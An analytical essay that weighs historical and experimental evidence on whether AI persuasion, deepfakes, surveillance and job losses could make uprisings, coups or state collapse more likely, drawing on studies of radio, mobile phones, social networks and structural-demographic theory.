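The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, a second will riot once one other person does, a third once two others do, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. The first person starts and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person instead needs to see two rioters, the first person riots alone, although the crowd is almost as angry as before. If someone convinced this second crowd that two people were already rioting, all 100 would eventually riot.

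In Granovetter's example, a small change in one person's attitude or one false report makes the difference between a lone rioter and a mass revolt. But the same change would have no effect on most crowds, and nobody can see people's thresholds in advance. The example shows that the danger is possible but not how common it is, and the best guide to that is the effects of earlier technologies.

### Radio in Rwanda

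In 1994 the radio station RTLM, run by Hutu extremists close to the government, urged Rwandans to kill the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, measured the effect of the broadcasts. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so he could compare villages whose reception differed largely by chance. He used prosecutions for genocide crimes to count how many people in each village had taken part.

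He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the violence, to the station. The broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. A survey of people who heard a message would therefore miss much of its influence.

Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* quotes the political scientist Scott Straus as arguing that the broadcasts gained significance "only when situated in a broader context of violence". The two findings are compatible, because reception could have accounted for differences between villages while the war, the militias and the orders of local officials explained why there was a genocide at all.

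Rwanda is strong evidence that mass media can draw ordinary people into extreme violence. But the authorities supported the killers, so joining in was much safer than rebelling would have been. The government that benefited from the broadcasts fell in July 1994 because a rebel army defeated it.

### Mobile phones in Africa

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, compared maps of mobile phone coverage in Africa with the locations of organised violence. They found that coverage substantially raised the probability of violent conflict in an area, and the result held up under several statistical methods. They think phones help armed groups coordinate and cooperate. Bailard (2015) studied ethnic groups instead of places and found mixed support for the two explanations she tested.

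Phones can also help the government. In Iraq, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence fell where mobile coverage expanded, possibly because residents could inform on insurgents with less risk. Which side benefits seems to depend on who makes better use of the network.

Protests are closer than insurgencies to the kind of revolt that AI is supposed to cause. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) used data for the whole of Africa from 1998 to 2012 and found that mobile phones helped to bring about mass protests, but only during economic downturns. Phone companies might have built their networks first in places already prone to protest, so they also estimated the effect using differences in coverage linked to lightning, since coverage spread more slowly where lightning was frequent. These estimates were, if anything, larger.

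When the economy worsened, protest rose more among people with phones, which Manacorda and Tesei attribute to better information. People with phones were also more responsive to their neighbours joining protests, which suggests easier coordination. Phones did not increase protest in good times, so they amplified grievances that already existed.

### A social network in Russia

Evidence from VK, the dominant Russian social network, most clearly separates belief from coordination. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines the 2011 protests, when many Russians accused the government of rigging a parliamentary election. Cities with many VK users might have protested more for reasons other than VK, such as having younger residents.

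To get around this problem, Enikolopov and colleagues looked at the home cities of the founder's fellow students, who were among the first users and whose cities the network reached early. The researchers controlled for how many students each city had sent to the same university several years earlier or later, so that cities that regularly sent students there would not distort the result. They found that a 10 per cent increase in VK's penetration raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 per cent and the number of protesters by 19 per cent. Readers who need exact figures can also consult the *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*.

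The network also increased support for the government, so a forecast based only on the government's popularity would have wrongly predicted fewer protests. It seems to have brought out more protesters by making it easier for them to coordinate. Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, as one would expect if the main benefit was having everyone on the same network.

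### Mobile internet and trust in government

The spread of 3G, the first widely used fast mobile internet, turned many people against their governments. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as coverage expanded, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The fall was larger where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet, so people learned more online that was new to them.

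Some of what people learned was true. In regions with 3G, corruption scandals did more to convince people that their government was corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, Guriev and colleagues found that approval of the government rose instead of falling as 3G spread. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties were unaffected. Voters therefore expressed their anger through elections, under the existing rules.

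### Whether any of these technologies brought down a regime

None of these studies of radio, phones, VK and 3G shows an effect on whether regimes survive. They could hardly have detected one, because they rely mostly on comparing places within the same country, and when a regime falls, it falls in every city at once, including those with no phone signal. Such comparisons can provide credible evidence of effects on protest, but they cannot show whether the protests changed the regime.

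Russia's protests of 2011 did not bring down the regime. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election of March 2012, and the government then raised the penalties for unauthorised demonstrations. To measure how persuasion and false reports affect regimes, researchers would have to compare whole countries, which are few and differ in many other ways.

The internet clearly helped to spread news of the Arab Spring, but events in Egypt cast some doubt on the popular claim that it caused the uprisings. Tunisians shared videos of the first protests on Facebook in December 2010, and satellite television showed them to the rest of the region. Egyptian activists used a Facebook page to call people onto the streets on 25 January 2011. Three days later the Egyptian government cut off almost all internet access for about five days, but the crowds continued to grow.

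Internet use also does little to explain which rulers fell. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 12 per cent of Yemenis and 14 per cent of Libyans were online in 2010, compared with 37 per cent of Tunisians and 55 per cent of Bahrainis. Rulers fell in Yemen, Libya and Tunisia, but Bahrain's king survived with the help of troops from Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. In Tunisia and Egypt the army refused to save the president, and in Libya foreign air forces helped the rebels win.

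The studies support only the claim that the internet probably made the protests of 2011 larger and helped them spread faster. The revolutions of 1848 spread across Europe within weeks without it. If AI resembles these earlier technologies, it will affect the number and size of protests more than whether regimes survive, and mostly when people already have a reason to protest.

### How well AI changes minds

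Unlike radio and social networks, AI can hold a separate conversation with each person. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest test of such conversations so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

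A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views by about 9 points compared with a control group, while a 200-word message written by the same model shifted them by about 6. One month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

Giving AI models personal information about the people they were trying to persuade made the models less than half a point more persuasive on average, though fears about AI persuasion often focus on messages tailored to each person's weaknesses. An instruction to pack the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, but the models then made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with about 30 per cent of the model's claims inaccurate.

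The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as the original GPT-4o. A government or rebel movement would therefore not need a leading AI company's help.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compares newer models with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

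| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from how much information it could produce. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It would have less chance to use this advantage during a revolt, with people reading short messages on their phones in the street.

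The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, though, telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so a propagandist may not need false claims even if they would go unnoticed.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked the participants to rate their political attitudes again. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that over months.

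### Why changed opinions are far from a revolt

A shift of 12.9 points means that the average rating on a 100-point scale moved by that much, not that 12.9 per cent of people changed sides. Some of the movement came from people who already agreed. The participants were discussing policies, and nobody has tested whether AI can persuade people to overthrow their government.

The participants had also been paid to sit through the conversation. If one adult in ten had such a conversation about a hated president, national opinion would shift by about 1.3 points at first, but the shift would be only 0.2 points some months later. People also influence their friends and neighbours, and the findings from Rwanda suggest that these effects can be large. Even so, a campaign that relied on changing opinions would need to reach many people in the few weeks before they were meant to act.

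Getting people to act is a separate problem. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The two experiments had 14,779 British participants, who had to give their name and email address to sign. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

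These effects are larger than many from earlier studies of canvassing and direct messages. But the versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the cause, while the people it prompted to act were mostly existing supporters.

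The effect on supporters is the more important of the two for the risk of an uprising. Where many people already hate the government, an organiser would need to get them to act more than to win converts. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss this danger.

Signing a petition in Britain, however, involves almost no effort or risk. The first experiment also included a slightly more tiring task, in which participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The AI added an average of 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. The evidence on small acts does not show how much AI could do to make people risk being shot at a protest in Kathmandu or Tehran, and the clicking task gives some reason to expect the effect to shrink as the effort or risk rises.

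Only about a third of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded since 2010, and the outcome often depends on whether soldiers will fire on protesters. An AI campaign aimed at soldiers might therefore do more damage than one aimed at the public. But officers watch their soldiers, and none of the experiments tested people who would face a court martial for agreeing.

### A false report that did bring people out

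One of the best cases for the power of false reports long predates AI. On 17 November 1989, police in Prague beat students at a peaceful march. A woman then claimed that they had killed a student named Martin Šmíd. Radio Free Europe and other foreign stations broadcast the story, and Czechoslovak television responded by showing that Šmíd was alive. By then students and actors had gone on strike, and the crowds soon grew to hundreds of thousands. The communist leadership resigned within a week of the march, and a government with a non-communist majority took office on 10 December.

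The report probably helped bring people out to protest in the first few days. But the police really had beaten hundreds of people, and Poland, Hungary and East Germany had already shown that the Soviet Union would no longer rescue communist governments. The regime would probably have fallen soon anyway. The case suggests that a false report can speed up a revolt when it is close to what people have just seen.

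### Gabon's disputed video

Writers on AI most often mention a case from Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia, and officials said little about his condition. At the New Year they released a video of him addressing the nation. His face looked stiff and he rarely blinked, and some opponents called the video a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI.

On 7 January 2019 soldiers took over the state radio station. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had strengthened doubts about whether the president could still do his job, and he called on the public to rise up. A few hundred people gathered near the station. Security forces dispersed them with tear gas, retook the building within hours and killed two of the plotters.

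Later forensic examinations found no sign of manipulation in the video, and Bongo's stroke would explain how he looked. The soldiers' statement was about his health and did not depend on the video being fake. At most, the suspicion of a deepfake added to the doubts of men who already had a real reason to think the president unfit. The video contributed to the timing of the attempt, but there is no good evidence that AI caused it. Soldiers did remove Bongo in August 2023, after a disputed election.

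### Coups that never happened

In May 2025 social media users spread reports of a coup in Côte d'Ivoire. Some posts claimed that soldiers had killed the head of the army and that President Alassane Ouattara was missing. Others showed crowds and burning buildings that were supposedly in Abidjan, the largest city. Conditions favoured such a rumour because a court had recently barred a leading opposition politician from the coming presidential election. The country's cybersecurity agency denied the reports, daily life in Abidjan went on and no coup attempt followed. Ouattara won another term in October.

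That December, a video made with AI showed a television reporter announcing that a colonel had seized power in France. It had more than 13 million views on Facebook. President Emmanuel Macron said that a worried African head of state had written to ask him what was happening. French officials asked Meta, which owns Facebook, to remove the video, but the company at first refused because it did not think the video broke its rules. The video caused some diplomatic confusion and a dispute about moderation, but it did not lead to any troop movements.

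The same kind of report might have much more effect in the middle of a real coup. Probability theory gives a simple rule for how far a report should change someone's mind:

Odds after the report = odds before the report × how many times likelier the report is if it is true

On an ordinary day, a French viewer might put the odds of a coup at 1 to 100,000. Even if a video reporting a coup were 100 times more likely to appear during a coup than otherwise, seeing it would raise the odds only to 1 to 1,000. The viewer could then settle the question by checking another news channel.

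An officer in the middle of an attempted coup might give the plotters an even chance of winning. If he then hears that the rest of the army has joined them, and thinks that report is ten times as likely if they are going to win as if they are not, the odds become 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91 per cent. Officers mostly try to end up on the winning side, so that would be enough to bring over even one who supported the government. He would need to believe the report for only a few hours. Unlike the viral videos of 2025, false reports in this setting affect a known cause of successful coups, which is officers' expectations about who will win.

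AI makes fakes easy to produce, and as they become common, people learn that such reports prove little. If the officer thinks the report is only 1.1 times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false, his estimate that it is true rises from 50 to about 52 per cent. Genuine appeals also become less convincing. Many viewers today might doubt a phone address like the one President Erdoğan made during Turkey's coup attempt of 2016, just as some people in Gabon doubted a video that seems to have been genuine.

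Governments could reduce this risk by arranging in advance how officers will confirm orders and how a president can prove that he is alive and free. Plotters would try to cut those connections first, so a false report is most dangerous when combined with an attack on telephones and broadcasters. Neither the persuasion experiments nor the known cases show how well such a combination would work.

### Facial recognition as a defence against protest

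Governments can also use AI to prevent revolts. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China. Its data cover 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. The researchers could use these data to check whether local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and what happened afterwards.

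The police did buy more of the technology, along with high-resolution cameras. The economists used the weather to test whether the technology worked, since simply counting later protests would have been misleading when the places that bought the most were also the most restless. Weather affects how likely people are to protest, regardless of what the police have bought. Weather that normally brought people out had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology, which suggests that the technology was suppressing protests.

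MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* explains that the contracts also helped the winning firms develop new products. Unrest therefore led governments to buy technology that discouraged further unrest, and their spending funded better technology.

The study has weaknesses. The list of incidents comes from news reports, and Chinese censors hide many protests from reporters. Local governments that bought facial recognition may also have hired more police or become stricter in other ways. Like the studies of phones and VK, it compares places within one country, so it can show an effect on local protest but not whether the technology helps the regime survive, which it had done for decades without facial recognition.

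Cameras have not prevented every protest in China since then. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in the city of Urumqi, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demonstrated against the government's strict Covid rules. Some called for Xi Jinping to step down. Police tracked down many participants afterwards, partly through their phones, and the demonstrations soon ended. Surveillance seems to have helped the police end them, but the government also abandoned most of the Covid rules within weeks.

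In the evidence on protest, only the study of facial recognition measures AI in use outside an experiment, and it suggests that AI makes autocracies more stable. The evidence that AI leads people to protest against a government so far comes only from paid conversations and acts that demand little of participants. In a state like China, which also censors the internet, AI is therefore more likely to reduce the risk of a successful uprising than to raise it, at least while the police remain willing to act on what the cameras show.

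The balance could be different in a poor autocracy that has few cameras and leaves the internet mostly open. If its economy is also shrinking, it has the conditions in which phones brought out crowds in Africa and 3G reduced trust in governments. AI could help organise people who are already angry, and a false report could spread faster than officials could deny it. Any increase in the risk of uprisings should be largest in such countries, many of which already have a high base rate.

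## Testing the claim that job losses from AI bring governments down

Mobile phones increased protests in Africa only when the economy was doing badly. AI could spread calls to protest, and it could also cause the economic downturn if it put enough people out of work.

In *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, describes how job losses from AI might lead to civil war. Earlier automation mostly hurt workers without degrees, who voted and protested but lacked the organisation to do much more. AI could replace lawyers, analysts and programmers, who often know people in government, business and the army. Some of them might lead already angry workers, and an attempt to suppress them could set off a revolution. Heath thinks democracies would be especially vulnerable because they are less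 willing than dictatorships to purge or jail surplus elites.

His argument depends on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone introduced in the 1980s and Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has developed since. The theory traces political breakdown to three pressures. Living standards stagnate or fall for most people (popular immiseration), more people want elite positions than there are positions to fill (elite overproduction), and the state runs short of money. In simplified form, Turchin's index of political stress multiplies them:

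Stress = popular immiseration × elite overproduction × state fiscal distress

If AI doubled the first two pressures and did not change the state's finances, stress would be four times as high as before. If taxes on AI companies also halved the state's fiscal distress, stress would be only twice as high as before.

The result also depends on how researchers measure living standards. Goldstone used real wages, as he explains in *A review essay on End Times* (2023), his review of Turchin's latest book. Turchin divides the median wage by GDP per head. Suppose AI doubled real GDP per head while the median wage only kept up with prices. Turchin's measure would halve, indicating a sharp rise in immiseration. Goldstone's measure would not change, because the typical worker could buy as much as before.

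### Where the figure of 75 per cent comes from

Heath repeats a warning that about 75 per cent of past societies in this condition suffered "some sort of political collapse". The figure comes from CrisisDB, a database of historical crises that Turchin and his colleagues built. According to Salon (2023), they had identified about 300 cases and good data was available for about 100. The 75 per cent refers to societies that had revolutions, civil wars or both, so it can include societies whose state survived.

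FJehn's *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (2024) describes a later version of the database, for which the researchers found 250 cases and had enough data to use 168. That version counts any attempt to overthrow the government by mass mobilisation as a revolution, even if it fails. Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) reports another figure from Turchin's book, the share of crises in which the state was conquered or broke up.

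| Outcome of the crisis | Share of cases | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution, civil war or both | 75% | Salon |
| End of the state by conquest or break-up | 60% | Dissident Voice |
| Civil war | About 50% | FJehn |
| Some kind of collapse | About 5% | FJehn |

The last two figures come from the later version. The 60 and 5 per cent figures probably measure different things, because a conquered kingdom loses its independence even if its tax collectors keep working for the conqueror. Heath calls the 75 per cent outcome "political collapse", which makes it sound like the rarest in the table.

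The way the researchers chose their cases is a bigger problem. Goldstone writes that they drew on countries that had already entered the crisis phase, and Turchin describes the cases as societies sliding into a crisis. Suppose that 200 societies had too many frustrated elites. Half stayed calm and left little trace in the records. The other half showed signs of unrest and entered the database, and 75 of those had a revolution or civil war. The rate in the database would be 75 per cent, but the rate for all 200 societies would be about 38 per cent.

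The team reduced this bias by looking for crises that could have become serious but did not. But its definition of a crisis includes signs of growing unrest or institutional decline, so a society with surplus elites and no such signs would not qualify. The team's observation in The Conversation that extreme inequality appears in nearly every major crisis has the same problem, because judging whether inequality is dangerous also requires knowing how often it appears in quiet times.

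Even at face value, the 75 per cent risk applies to a whole crisis rather than a decade, and the median crisis in the later version lasted 22 years. If the risk were constant over that time, it would be about 6 per cent a year, or 47 per cent over ten years. That is serious, but about the same as the risk for countries flagged in the test of Goldstone's four-predictor model. On the same assumption, the 5 per cent chance of collapse becomes about 2.3 per cent over ten years, close to the 2 per cent for an average modern country.

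Some cases also have little in common with a modern state. The first entry in the raw data from Seshat, the historical databank behind CrisisDB, is Cahokia, a Native American city that its people abandoned between 1200 and 1250. The coders recorded no civil war there and could not tell whether there had been a revolution.

### What would refute the theory

The theory predicts that a major outbreak becomes more likely as stress rises, but not what form the crisis will take or how severe it will be, as Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Crises Averted*. They examine four societies that avoided the worst outcomes through reform: early republican Rome, England and Russia in the nineteenth century, and the United States in the Progressive Era. In some, rulers also suppressed dissent or relied on their colonies to relieve the pressure. No outcome can refute the theory if unrest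 confirms it and calm counts as a crisis averted.

Members of the same team have published evidence against a standard path to ruin. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) find that the consequences of the 168 crises were largely unpredictable and did not correlate with one another. FJehn adds that if history moved in the cycles Turchin describes, states should tend to end in a major crisis, and that the data do not show this.

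In 2010 Turchin warned of growing instability in the United States and western Europe around 2020, and Goldstone counts the January 2021 attack on the Capitol as evidence for the theory. Fortune (2024) noted that the assassinations and lynchings in Turchin's model had not happened. That was before a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and others killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The forecast deserves some credit, but one country's record over one decade cannot show how often such warnings come true.

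Researchers could test the theory properly by calculating the stress index for every country with data, publishing the scores, and later comparing them with what happened. The theory would fail if countries with high scores had no more revolutions or civil wars than the rest, or if the scores did not improve the four-predictor model's predictions. Turchin and his colleagues have planned a similar test for Japan, comparing their theory's predictions of instability with other explanations.

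Goldstone says the model explains dozens of revolutions better than any alternative, though he admits a "rather strong vested interest" in its success. Some cases are open to other readings. Mubarak's government in Egypt expanded the universities without creating jobs for the graduates, who played a major part in the protests of 2011. A reviewer in Compact asks whether the graduates were decisive, since Mubarak's opponents also included many more religious Muslims from the countryside.

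Goldstone's summary of three post-Soviet protest movements suggests that whether a government survives protests depends more on the people who hold elite posts than on those who want them. The governments of Russia in 2011 and Belarus in 2020 survived mass protests because military and administrative elites stayed loyal. In Ukraine in 2014 those elites split, and the president fled. If AI put young lawyers out of work, more people would protest, but the military and administrative elites would not necessarily split.

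### Ageing populations instead of surplus elites

*Using AI to model future societal instability* (Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, 2025) compares the United States, Sweden, India and China. The three Oxford researchers expect instability to come from government budgets, as fewer people of working age pay taxes and more old people need pensions and health care.

The share of China's population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2010 and will fall by about 15 percentage points by 2050, compared with about four points in the United States and two in Sweden and India. Zeng and colleagues forecast a fiscal crisis in China and more manageable strains elsewhere. They see Trump's rise and European populism as part of a gradual political shift, whereas Turchin sees a crisis. They also point out that well-educated groups with low incomes have long existed without destabilising politics.

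Their forecast is little help in predicting revolt, because it extends the ratio of revenue to spending in a straight line from the latest three years of data and includes no measure of unrest. They also gave their data to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whose budget forecasts partly agreed with theirs. This is weak support, because forecasts made from the same data are not independent evidence.

The two theories differ most on what AI would do to China. By Turchin's reasoning, China is already producing graduates faster than good jobs, and AI would make the surplus worse. Zeng and colleagues' reasoning implies that China is running short of workers, so machines could relieve the pressure by doing some of the work, provided the government found a way to tax the machines' output.

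### What economic shocks have done

The economists Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 25 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries had about one and a half such incidents a year when government spending was rising, and about three when governments cut spending by 5 per cent of GDP or more. Tax increases had much less effect. Unemployment caused by AI might therefore be most dangerous if falling tax revenue also forced a government to cut benefits.

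Financial crises push voters towards the extremes. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent on average, so a party with 10 per cent of the vote would rise to 13. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect, and most of the political damage faded within ten years.

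The closest precedent for anger at machines is the Captain Swing riots in England, which began in 1830. Farm labourers who had depended on threshing grain by hand for winter work burned barns and smashed the machines that replaced them. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify which parishes had threshing machines, and found that those parishes were much more likely to riot. They got a similar result when they predicted where farmers would adopt the machines from how well the soil suited wheat, so the machines probably helped cause the riots.

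The riots did not bring down the state. Soldiers and magistrates suppressed them, and the authorities executed 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. But the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots gave more support to candidates for parliamentary reform in the 1831 election. Machine-breaking thus contributed to the act of Parliament that extended the vote the following year.

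Economic shocks can also set off coups. Nam Kyu Kim used changes in rainfall and temperature to isolate falls in growth that plotters could not have caused, and found that these falls made coup attempts more likely. This step matters because causation also runs the other way. Stulz (2023) reports that political crises make economic crises more likely. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found that drought in sub-Saharan Africa made moves to democracy more likely, so hardship can weaken dictators as well as elected leaders. Weather affects income most in poor farming countries, so these results may not apply to office workers who lose their jobs in rich countries.

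### Why Greece did not follow Germany

The table compares two democracies that fell in the Depression with two that survived slumps of similar size. The economic figures are approximate.

| Country | Fall in output | Peak unemployment | Age of democracy when the slump began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1928–1932 | 16% | 30% | About 10 years | Dictatorship in 1933 |
| Austria, 1929–1933 | 22% | 26% | About 10 years | Dictatorship in 1933–34 |
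| United States, 1929–1933 | 26% | 25% | Over 100 years | Democracy survived |
| Greece, 2008–2013 | 26% | 28% | 34 years | Democracy survived |

Some democracies survived slumps as deep as those in which others fell. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke studied elections between the world wars and found that long depressions helped far-right parties most in countries with little experience of democracy. Germany and Austria were such countries, but the United States was not, and neither was Greece by 2008.

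The slump weakened support for democracy in Germany and Austria, but political insiders overthrew it. Gary King and colleagues found that jobless Germans tended to vote for the Communists, while the Nazis gained more from people who had work but feared poverty, such as small shopkeepers. Conservatives around President Hindenburg then persuaded him to make Hitler chancellor. In Austria, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss stopped parliament from meeting.

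Germany also fits structural-demographic theory poorly. Turchin attributes the turmoil of the Weimar Republic to defeat in the First World War, not to the pressures in his model. If he is right, the best-known collapse of a democracy during mass unemployment is not evidence that elite overproduction destabilises states.

Greece is a hard test of the theory because more than half of the young people who wanted work could not find it, and many of them had degrees. The governing socialist party fell from 44 per cent of the vote in 2009 to 13 per cent in May 2012. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, won about 7 per cent and entered parliament, but in 2020 a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. A radical left party won power in 2015 and left office after losing the 2019 election.

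Greece was richer than most democracies have been when they failed, and it had other advantages. Its European partners and the International Monetary Fund lent it enough to keep paying pensions and salaries, though in return for deep cuts. Hundreds of thousands of Greeks, including many graduates, moved abroad for work. If AI reduced demand for graduates everywhere at once, emigration would help much less, and governments in trouble might find no one able to lend to them.

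### How much work AI has taken so far

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. An update in August 2026 put the gap at 19 per cent, but its title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

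Turchin's theory is about people like these young workers, many of whom studied for careers they now cannot enter. But there are few of them. If about 2.5 million young Americans worked in the most exposed jobs, a shortfall of 19 per cent would be about 475,000 jobs, or 0.3 per cent of the labour force. Some of the people affected will have found other work.

Other studies have found smaller effects. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the American workforce had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found almost no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Averages can conceal losses among new entrants, so these results do not contradict the Stanford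 study. Higher interest rates and technology companies' overhiring in 2021 may also explain part of the fall in junior jobs.

Revised payroll figures show that American employers added only about 180,000 jobs in all of 2025, yet unemployment was 4.4 per cent that December. Unemployment would have to rise to about six times that level to match the slumps in the table. A forecast that AI will bring down a rich democracy through unemployment therefore depends on AI causing far larger job losses than researchers have measured so far. Those losses could still come quickly if AI systems learned to do whole jobs instead of parts of them.

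### If governments no longer need workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect job losses from AI to weaken citizens' influence over their governments rather than cause a revolt. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and staff the army and the civil service. If AI did most of the work, governments could raise their revenue from AI companies. They would then have less reason to educate people or listen to them, and less to lose by taking away their rights.

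Citizens would also lose their means of resistance. A strike achieves nothing if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and a tax revolt achieves little when wages supply little of the revenue. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue while elected officials no longer made the important decisions. Such a state would be less accountable to its people and perhaps more stable, so the harm would not appear in a record of coups and collapses.

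Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar decline, in which the usual safeguards only delay the point of no return, from 15–20 years to 25–35. These figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, not from data on real governments.

Oil states provide better evidence. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives on income from outside its own economy, such as oil exports. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil income let their rulers keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for strong security forces. This pattern is part of the "resource curse", the harm that natural wealth can do to a country.

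Oil also seems to keep rulers in power. Benjamin Smith studied 107 developing countries from 1960 to 1999 and found that regimes with more oil wealth lasted longer and faced fewer protests and civil wars, even after the price of oil collapsed in the 1980s. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that oil income protected autocracies mainly against rival autocrats. Oil income was associated with higher military spending, which may have discouraged coups.

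Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the resource curse. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing oil wealth did not make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect began in the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil from foreign companies. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one. By analogy, AI revenue should do the least harm where citizens already have strong institutions for controlling the government, and the most where a dictator can spend it as he likes.

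The comparison with oil also has limits. A strike by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 nearly stopped exports and helped bring down the shah. A state that relied on AI for its revenue would likewise depend on the people who ran its data centres and power stations, although there might be few of them and AI might eventually replace them too. Most oil states own their oil, whereas private companies own most AI systems. A government that taxed those companies instead of its citizens might give the companies the leverage that citizens had lost.

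The government would have to act to bring about this change in revenue. In 2024, income and payroll taxes on individuals supplied about 84 per cent of American federal revenue, and corporate tax about 11 per cent. If wages fell by a quarter and taxes on individuals fell in proportion, the government would lose 21 per cent of its revenue, and corporate tax receipts would have to almost triple to replace it. If people lost their jobs before the government had found new revenue, it would have to borrow or cut spending just when more people needed help. Revolt would be most likely during that period, even if the state became harder to overthrow afterwards.

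Some countries could have the unemployment that Heath fears without the new revenue that Kulveit and colleagues expect. The Philippines has about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work. If foreign customers replaced them with AI, the country would lose their wages and taxes, and the profits would go to companies in the United States or China that it could not easily tax. Falling revenue has preceded state collapse mainly where political groups had already armed themselves, so the danger would be greatest in countries with both falling revenue and armed groups.

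## Combining historical rates and AI mechanisms into an estimate

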